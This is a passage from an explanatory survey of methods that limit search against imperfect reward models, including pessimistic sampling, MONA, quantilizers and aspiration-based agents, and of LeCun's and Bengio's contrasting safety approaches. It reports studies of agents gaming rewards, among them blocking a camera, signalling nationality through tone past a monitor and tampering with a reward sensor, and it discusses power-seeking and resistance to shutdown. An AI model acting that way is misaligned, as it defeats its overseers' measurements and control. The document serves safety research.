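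The program draws from the new distribution by *rejection sampling*. It estimates t from a batch of candidates, then considers candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier. It returns the first one it accepts. If it reaches the limit of n candidates without accepting any, it draws one more and returns it without selection. A higher limit makes this fallback less likely but does not make the accepted outputs more extreme.

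For the three types of letter, with no limit on n, the results depend on β as follows.

| β | Average draws needed | Chance of an exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 9 | 9% | 0.38 |
| 0.12 | 17 | 17% | 0.67 |
| 0.06 | 24 | 24% | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 39 | 39% | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100% | −1 |

At its best setting, the method beats the best of 17 (0.67 against 0.55) with about the same number of draws, and a bigger budget does not hurt it. At a bad setting it returns only exploits. The formula for the ideal β depends on C and ε, which an operator rarely knows, so choosing β still requires true-reward labels, as choosing n did. The advantage is that the chosen β stays valid when the computing budget changes.

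For a fixed β, the guarantee that performance does not degrade with n only sets a floor. Huang and colleagues note that the true reward may still fall towards that floor as n grows if it starts above it. The theory does favour their method as scorers improve. Cutting ε by a factor of ten cuts the method's best bound by the same factor, while the bound for best-of-n shrinks by a factor of less than five.

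They tested both methods on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model with no selection.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
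| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented a loss but gained almost nothing over a single draw. With the two strongest, it made no clear difference. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the team used the best β but did not tune n. Many of the differences on two other benchmarks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that pessimism showed little advantage because answers were marked right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal. They expect a larger advantage on tasks such as grading whole proofs, but they did not test any.

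### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) criticizes that method as too conservative, because it restrains all departures from the base distribution equally, including those towards better answers. The paper's own method, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar and then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

The team measured unfamiliarity by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They trained it on the language model's own answers to ordinary problems, so its prediction error is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. The adjusted score is the reward model's score minus λ times the squared prediction error. Training requires prompts but no correct answers. At inference, computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

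The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. The team trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
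| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The caution penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points with the penalty. On both of the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer would have worked better. This result reflects the weakness of this reward model as much as the strength of the penalty.

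Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format for the final number, and the paper suggests this made it look unfamiliar. Favoring properly formatted answers would help on many benchmarks without detecting bad reasoning.

The strength of the penalty matters less than β does in the letter example. On GSM8K, any λ from 0.6 to 1 kept accuracy near 80% with 512 candidates. Larger predictors matched the reward model's representations better but gave somewhat lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the odd answers well. The penalty would miss an exploit that resembles ordinary answers, and it could make an original answer lose to a conventional one. The second problem is small for grade-school arithmetic but could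 be large for research, where the useful answer may be one nobody has seen before.

### Planning fewer steps ahead

A common way to limit a planner is to shorten its horizon and replan often. Each new plan starts from an observed state instead of a predicted one, so errors have fewer steps to build up. The right horizon depends on the accuracy of the world model, which varies between situations and improves with training, so a fixed horizon is often too long in some situations and too short in others.

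*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2019) sets the planning horizon separately for each state. The program compares predicted and observed next states to learn how much error to expect over a given number of steps from each starting point. It then averages the value estimates from different horizons, giving less weight to those with more expected error. In one test, an agent moved around a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed horizon failed to settle on a solution. The adaptive version planned further ahead where the model was good, and it beat learning without a model.

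In *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained several world models on the same task and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error. They stopped each simulated path as soon as the disagreement passed a threshold. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average path grew from 2 steps to 12 as the models improved. They also subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the reward. A moderate penalty improved final performance, but a larger one kept the robot from exploring and made performance worse.

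Both studies used the horizon during training. Li and colleagues use planning to train a policy that then acts without it, while Xiao and colleagues use the simulated steps to improve value estimates. A planner could apply the same stopping rules when choosing actions, but these results do not measure how well that would work. Disagreement between models can also miss errors, since models trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistakes.

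Adaptive horizons restrict planning only where the world model's predictions are poor. If the objective is wrong, a better world model increases the risk, because the rule then lets the planner search further ahead for ways to exploit the objective. Even with a horizon of three steps, an agent can pursue a goal hundreds of steps away, because these methods add an estimate of all later rewards at the last simulated step.

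### MONA: a short horizon in training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses long-range foresight by changing how actions earn credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up an exploit now and collect the reward later. In MONA, an action earns credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval score, which reflects how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer, a person or a model standing in for one, must judge the action before seeing its results. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

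The team at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for both kinds of training.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests checked that they were correct, but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that passed them but failed a hidden set of better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on the hidden tests.

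In the second, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not flag this. With MONA, changing the stated nationality did not affect the model's performance.

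The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Agents with longer training horizons learned to block the camera. When the team added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

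*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how much MONA's results on the same grid depend on the approval score. In the original team's released data, ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never did and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval score with a learned one. The exploit still did not appear, but the best agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the exploit, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

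Approval that depends on results can bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. It rules out good plans that the overseer would not have understood, like the move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. For these reasons, the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

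MONA limits what training rewards but does not limit how much the finished model may search. A model trained one step at a time can still plan, just as a language model trained to predict one token at a time can still write a coherent essay. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step exploits but does not guarantee that the model avoids them. If an operator later ran the model inside a planner with a long horizon and a flawed score, the search could find the same exploits even though training had not taught them.

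### Models that already cheat and users who try again

All the caps on selection are relative to the base distribution, so they protect less when that distribution already contains many exploits. Suppose an exploit wins whenever the pool contains one, and the operator accepts a 10% chance of that. If one output in 10,000 is an exploit, the cap is 1,053 candidates. If one in 100 is, the cap is 10, and if one in ten is, the cap is a single candidate, which rules out search. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate of specification gaming considerably, so a cap that was safe for one version of a model may be unsafe for the next.

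The softer methods have the same weakness. With λ at 0, Soft best-of-n returns an ordinary draw from the base model, which may be an exploit, and InferenceTimePessimism does the same whenever it accepts none of its candidates. Caution may do worse, because its predictor is trained on the model's own answers, so exploits the model often produces will resemble the training data and go unpenalized. Training the predictor on answers that people had checked would reduce this problem, but the method would then need labels.

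Repeated use can undo a cap. If a user runs a best-of-16 system 16 times and keeps the result with the highest proxy reward, this is exactly best-of-256. In the letter example, the true reward drops from 0.55 to −0.85. InferenceTimePessimism is no safer, because its guarantee covers only a single run. At its best setting, 17% of the letters it returns are exploits, so 16 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one exploit, which will then have the highest score.

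A tenant who reads the 16 letters and can tell good advice from bluster is selecting on the true reward and will almost certainly find a good letter, but one who is impressed by the legal threats that the reward model scores highly will pick an exploit.

Even if no user retries, an agent that makes many decisions can search more than a cap was meant to allow. If 1% of possible actions are exploits and the agent takes the first action it samples each time, it has a 39% chance of using at least one exploit in 50 actions. Choosing the best of only four samples at each step raises this to 87%. To be effective, a cap would have to cover the whole task, including retries. An operator can count the retries from one account, but not those that a user spreads over several accounts or runs on a downloaded model.

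## Satisficing and quantilizing

A capped search still returns the highest-scoring letter it can find within its cap. An operator could instead accept any letter that scores well enough, or pick at random among the better ones. For one particular way of picking at random, there is a proven limit on how much harm the selection can add.

### Stopping at good enough

In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An animal searching for food, for example, only needs to find enough to eat. A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts an option whose score passes a threshold.

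Satisficing can work well on the three types of letter, where 89% are ordinary (proxy reward 0), 10% are good (proxy reward 1) and 1% are exploits (proxy reward 2). Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 1 and sends the first letter that passes, which takes about nine draws on average. Ten of every eleven passing letters are good and one is an exploit, so the expected true reward is 10/11 − 1/11, or 0.82. Best-of-n never gets above 0.55 on the same letters. With a threshold of 2, however, only exploits pass, and the true reward is −1.

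The good result depends on drawing letters one at a time from the base distribution. A threshold determines which letters are acceptable, but not which of them the system returns. An exploit that scores 2 also passes a threshold of 1, and a program that edits a letter word by word to raise its score might reach an exploit before it reaches a good letter. A planner that stops once the predicted distance to the goal is small enough has the same weakness, because a bad plan can pass the threshold as easily as a sound one if the prediction is wrong.

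Satisficing also differs from stopping when more search costs too much. An operator who stops when another draw would cost more than its expected gain is still maximizing, with the cost included in the objective. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, this operator will search more, while a satisficer with a fixed threshold will not.

### When building a maximizer is good enough

If a satisficer can write and run programs, its acceptable options may include creating a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that values each paperclip equally and is satisfied once the expected number reaches nine. The agent could stop when it is 90% sure of having built ten, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position.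 Rewriting itself would therefore also meet the agent's target, and would be the easier option if the rewrite is simple and the original plan is complicated.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of nine paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would refuse it and get ten, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

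The example assumes the contestant decides one move at a time. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the first prize without rewriting herself, but she would be acting as a maximizer anyway. Another commenter pointed out that this happens only when the best strategy is the only one that reaches the target. If several strategies reach it, she can still choose among them as she did before.

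Other commenters objected to Armstrong's definition and proposed capping the agent's utility at nine, so that extra paperclips are worth nothing to it. A 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips satisfies Armstrong's satisficer, because the expected number is ten, but it is almost worthless to an agent with capped utility. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer of a bounded quantity. The post mentions that this agent could go wrong by counting its paperclips obsessively, because it can always become slightly more certain that it has enough.

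The post's main argument supports a weaker claim than its title. If becoming a maximizer is one of many actions that reach the threshold, the satisficer has no reason to prefer it to the others, but also no reason to avoid it, so a threshold is weak protection. The argument doesn't apply to a program that can only choose among letters. It could apply to a coding agent told to get a test score above 90%, since writing a program that searches for high scores would be an ordinary way to do the job.

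### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper as a way to choose among acceptable options. The agent ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Every action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the rest become impossible. With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution could produce.

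The satisficer that drew letters until one scored at least 1 was a quantilizer with q = 0.11, because 11% of letters pass. The two rules differ if the scorer changes. If it starts giving every letter an extra point, all the letters pass the old threshold, but the top 11% are still the same letters.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a definition that also covers an action lying across the edge of the top fraction. That action gets only the probability left over by the actions above it. For every action, then,

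Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, which can be any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's.

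The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor's example of a dangerous maximizer is a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader's decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash. A decision by a quantilizer with q = 0.1, based on such traders' decisions, has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, even if crashes are very profitable and nobody thought to forbid them.

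A quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy reward of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. It gives the top-ranked action as much probability as this limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A strategy that exceeds the limit for any action loses the guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action. Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that penalizing unusual actions is not enough if the agent then always takes the single best one. That action may be so rare in the base distribution that people's ordinary behaviour is almost no evidence that it is safe.

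Taylor's design also offers an answer to Armstrong's argument. As MIRI puts it, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a person would respond to a task by building a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

### Best-of-n has the same guarantee

Best-of-n satisfies the same bound, with n in place of 1/q. If costs are never negative, the winner's cost cannot exceed the total cost of all n candidates, and the expected total is n times the expected cost of a single draw. The formula for how selection changes probabilities gives the same bound, since n·u^(n−1) is never greater than n.

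Best-of-64 and a quantilizer with q = 1/64 can therefore both raise the expected cost at most 64-fold. They use this allowance differently.

| | Best of 64 | Quantilizer, q = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost, relative to the base | 64 times | 64 times |
| Average position in the ranking | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Chance that the output is in the top 1/64 | 63.5% | 100% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.17 | 4.16 |

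With the same worst-case limit, a quantilizer selects more strongly for high-ranked outputs than best-of-n sampling does. Whether this helps depends on what is at the top of the ranking, as the letters show when 1/q is equal or close to n.

| q | Chance of an exploit, quantilizer | Expected true reward, quantilizer | Expected true reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 (n = 1) |
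| 0.5 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.17 (n = 2) |
| 0.11 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.48 (n = 9) |
| 1/16 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.55 (n = 16) |
| 1/64 | 64% | −0.28 | 0.05 (n = 64) |
| 0.01 | 100% | −1 | −0.27 (n = 100) |

At q = 0.11, the quantilizer excludes every ordinary letter and treats good letters and exploits alike. Best-of-9 returns an ordinary letter 35% of the time, and favours an exploit over a good letter whenever its nine samples include both. InferenceTimePessimism reached only 0.67 at its best setting, because it raises the probability of exploits more than that of good letters.

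When q is small, the quantilizer does worse than best-of-n because nearly all the letters it returns are exploits. Choosing q well, like choosing a cap on n, requires knowing where the exploits begin. If exploits made up 5% of letters instead of 1%, replacing ordinary ones, the true reward at q = 1/16 would fall from 0.68 to −0.6.

An operator can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N candidates and picking one at random from the top k. Each candidate has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the expected harm is at most N/k times that of a single draw. Best-of-n is the case where k is 1. With 64 letters and a random pick from the top seven, the expected harm is at most about nine times that of a single draw, and the expected true reward is 0.68, far above that of best-of-64. The true reward falls short of 0.82 because some pools have fewer than seven letters with a higher proxy reward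 than ordinary letters, so the top seven include ordinary letters.

This makes quantilizers easy to test on language models using only the pool of answers from a gold-model experiment. The average gold score of the pool's top fraction q estimates how well a quantilizer would have done.

### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

A limit on cost does not by itself show that the quantilizer's choice will be good overall. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward U and a hidden part I, which the proxy leaves out. In the base distribution, the average of I is at least −k. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

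(average U under the quantilizer) − k/q.

An exploit has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1, so its hidden part is −3. Since exploits are 1% of letters, k is 0.03. With q = 1/16, the average proxy reward is 1.16 and k/q is 0.48, so the true reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.68. The quantilizer's actual true reward is exactly 0.68, because all the exploits are at the top of the ranking, where they do the most damage. The corresponding guarantee for best-of-64 is 1.47 − 64 × 0.03, or −0.45, but its actual true reward is 0.05 because it makes exploits 47 times as likely, rather than the 64 times used in the guarantee.

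The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can also be positive. Suppose one action does a million units of hidden harm and another, equally common, does a million units of hidden good. Their hidden effects average to zero under the base distribution, so it appears safe. But if the harmful action scores well and the helpful one scores badly, a quantilizer keeps only the harmful one.

Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee in each case:

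| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizing, for a suitable q |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Copying the base distribution or maximizing the proxy |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Copying the base distribution |

If hidden benefits can be as large as c, the quantilizer's guarantee also drops by c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1, the drop is 9c, which could easily exceed any gain from selection.

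*When to use quantilization* concludes that a fully autonomous AI would be in the last row, because its actions could have enormous effects of either kind. A quantilizer is better suited to narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. People's usual behaviour must also include the precautions that the proxy leaves out. For instance, a trader who never mentions market crashes might still avoid causing them out of habit. And the proxy reward must rise fast enough among the better actions to make up for the added risk; if it is nearly flat, copying the base distribution is better.

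### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative to the quantilizer's base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. A record of what people do is the obvious source for it, but a record contains a limited number of actions, so in practice a network has to learn to imitate them. The quantilizer can then amplify the network's errors. If people take a harmful action one time in a million and the network gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it one time in 1,000.

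The easiest base distribution for a chatbot is its own output, which may already contain many exploits after reinforcement learning. The operator could instead use an earlier version of the model, trained only to imitate human writing. This version should have fewer learned exploits, but it would probably be worse at the task, and human writing also includes some manipulation and bad advice.

Another objection concerns very rare, very large harms. If there is no limit to how bad an action can be, the base distribution's expected harm may be enormous, and a bound of ten times that amount is not reassuring. The quantilizer can still limit the *probability* of a catastrophe, however bad it would be, because the same bound applies when any catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0. With q = 0.01, a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution becomes at most one in ten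 million.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many decisions the system makes. The bound allows an average of one catastrophe about every 27,000 years if the system makes one decision a day, but one every day if it makes ten million. At that higher rate, the base distribution would cause one about every 100 days.

### Guarantees over many steps

MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly. But if each decision has its own cost that doesn't depend on the others, the total expected cost is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A trader who quantilizes ten unrelated decisions with q = 0.1 has a total expected cost of at most ten times the base total.

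Quantilizing at each step can fail to prevent harm that depends on a combination of steps. A quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring tenth of actions can make each step ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten independent steps can become 10^10 times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires ten specific actions in a row, each of which people take 10% of the time. People would complete the sequence by chance once in ten billion attempts. If each action is in the top-scoring tenth at its step, the quantilizer completes the sequence every time. Repeated selection in beam search builds up optimization pressure in the same way.

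The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans. It ranks ten-step plans and picks at random from the top tenth, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. If the agent may need to react to events, each plan must include rules for different circumstances.

This protection reduces the gain in proxy reward. If each step's score is independent and follows a bell curve, the top tenth of scores averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting from the top tenth at each of ten steps gains 17.5 single-step standard deviations. The total score of a ten-step plan has a standard deviation only √10, or about 3.2, times that of a single step, so selecting from the top tenth of whole plans gains 5.5. The agent gives up more than two-thirds of the gain to reduce its worst-case multiplier from ten billion to ten.

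### Benefits are limited too

The proof also limits benefits, because it applies to any quantity that is never negative. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a mathematical problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. To make success likely, the operator would have to set q near one in a million, which allows expected harm to rise by up to a millionfold. Drawing from the top millionth would also take about a million samples.

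Quantilizers are therefore most useful when the base distribution is already fairly competent. Ten per cent of the chatbot's letters are good, so a little selection makes a good letter likely. In research, where the best ideas may be ones almost nobody would have, the same limit on selection could remove most of the value of the search.

Taylor suggested a partial remedy called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a chosen domain. This would allow larger benefits elsewhere, but the designers must know which domain needs protection, while the original guarantee covers harms they have not thought of.

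### Two sets of experiments

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is false in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They proved that without some assumption about which rewards can be false, no agent can do well in every case. Even if only a few states are corrupt and good states are common, an agent can end up with almost no true reward, whether it maximizes observed reward or treats it only as evidence of the true reward.

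Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose there are N states, m of them are corrupt, and rewards range from 0 to 1. The team assumes that good states are plentiful: at least half have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold. Even if all the corrupt ones pass and are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

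δ × (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

This lower bound is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Random choice helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers. Everitt and colleagues note that choosing at random would gain nothing if corruption were scattered at random.

They tested the idea on a small grid. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning and softmax Q-learning are standard reinforcement learning methods. The softmax version chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. The last row gives the calculated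 reward for an agent that is equally likely to settle on the corrupt tile or any one of the goal tiles.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Equal chance of each tile (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

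With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agents did about as well as calculated. With one, the results for the two higher thresholds were much worse, which the theory doesn't explain, since all three thresholds accept the same tiles. The observed reward in those runs was close to 1, so the agents usually settled on the corrupt tile. Individual runs can also differ greatly from the averages, because a run that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost no true reward. Even with four goal tiles, this should happen in about a fifth of runs.

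Softmax did poorly although it also chooses at random. Everitt and colleagues explain this with a case in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. Choosing at random among actions nearly always leads to the corrupt state, while choosing among states gives an even chance. The same problem affects a choice among whole strategies if most of the high-scoring ones visit the same corrupt state. The team's general version of the agent avoids this by choosing among strategies that get their rewards from different states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is also much weaker when the agent can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward.

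Carey's experiments used more complex tasks. The team took recordings of people playing three games, ranked them by proxy reward, and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction.

| Task | Proxy reward | What counted as success | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
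| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

Agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward gamed it in all three tasks. The hopper, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these maximizers on every task. They clearly beat simple imitation of all the recordings only on Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

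These results are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents extreme gaming, but imitation alone also does this, and the evidence that quantilizing adds anything is weak. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the cost guarantee, and quantilizing did not help there. One reason may be a shortage of data, since the top 1% of its 380 recordings is about four games, compared with 38 recordings for Hopper. This limit would matter less for choosing among a language model's answers, because the operator can generate as many samples as they are willing to pay for.

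### Power-seeking without maximizing

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that one argument for this does not require the system to be a maximizer.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end with Pac-Man dying to a nearby ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer dies under the two assignments that give death the highest utility and survives under the four that give a fruit the highest utility, which is twice as many.

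The general theorem concerns *retargetable* decision procedures, whose choices change when someone rearranges their settings. Suppose that every setting that favours outcomes in group A can be rearranged in n ways into settings that favour group B, with no two rearrangements giving the same result. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. Staying alive keeps more outcomes available, so B is often the group that an agent can reach only by preserving its options.

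A satisficer can fit this pattern. Suppose it accepts any ending with a utility of at least 5 and picks among them at random. Under two of the six assignments, death falls below the threshold and Pac-Man always survives. Under the other four, death and one of the two fruit endings pass, so Pac-Man survives half the time. Death is never more likely than survival. A quantilizer that treats the three endings as equally likely and keeps the top two-thirds behaves the same way.

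An agent that ignores utility and picks an ending at random is also more likely to survive than not, since two of the three endings involve survival. Turner and Tadepalli include random choice among their examples. The tendency arises because survival keeps more options open, and softer selection does not remove it.

A suitable base distribution can make the theorem's condition fail. Suppose people in the agent's position would accept being switched off 99% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then resists at most 10% of the time, so no rearrangement of the outcomes' utilities makes resistance the more likely choice. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could resist every time. The theorem also counts possible settings without considering how likely developers are to choose each one, so it does not give the probability that a real system will seek power.

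### Agents that aim for a target

Quantilizers still rank their options by a proxy reward, so a badly wrong ranking limits what any choice of q can achieve. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme that tries to do without a utility function. It argues that safety researchers should put much more effort into agents that do not maximize an objective, because no one may be able to write an objective that makes a very capable agent behave well. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* lists two posts from April 2024 that develop the idea, one of which gives a formal framework and a basic algorithm.

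An aspiration is a target level for some outcome. For example, a heating system might aim for a room temperature between 20 and 22 degrees and treat all temperatures in that range as equally good. It would gain nothing by pushing the temperature to an extreme. But it could reach 21 degrees by turning on a radiator, blocking the air vents or locking the windows so that nobody can open them, and all three meet the target equally well. As with Armstrong's satisficer, the designers still need a rule for choosing among the actions that meet the target.

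## Whether limited search is a middle ground between LeCun and Bengio

LeCun and Bengio both expect capable AI to contain a world model, but they disagree about what to build on top of it. LeCun would add an optimizer that searches for the best actions. Bengio would start with a system that only estimates probabilities and use its estimates to check anything that acts.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun sees search at inference time as a large part of what today's AI systems lack. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he describes planning as a search through a world model. The user specifies a target state, and the system will "use an optimization procedure to infer a sequence of interventions" that leads there. LeCun says people do this whenever they plan in a new situation, and he would use the same procedure to design chemical compounds, treat patients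 and control robots. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his related complaint that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response, however hard the question.

Safety is supposed to come from what the planner minimizes. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module that outputs a single number, the agent's predicted "discomfort". One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable" and covers immediate problems such as damage to the agent or a breach of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The other part, the critic, is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. The argument for control is that such a planner can only minimize its objectives, so whoever writes them controls it.

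The intrinsic cost is immutable in that training cannot change it, but the planner may still choose a plan that breaks a guardrail. If the module simply adds its costs together, a plan that incurs a guardrail penalty of 100 but lowers the task cost by 120 beats a plan that respects the guardrail. Engineers could prevent this by making the planner reject every plan predicted to break a guardrail, however much it lowers the task cost. But the intrinsic cost measures only immediate discomfort, so beyond the planning horizon the system relies on the critic, which learns from data and can be wrong.

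The blog post *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the architecture in LeCun's 2022 paper might lead to AI that people can steer. But it argues that this would first require solving a hard problem with the intrinsic cost module, which is meant to make the system safe.

### Bengio's predictor

Bengio and colleagues write that "increased optimization power amplifies the risks of misalignment". Their alternative, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system has no persistent goals, and its only output is a probability. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the probability exceeds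 a limit people set.

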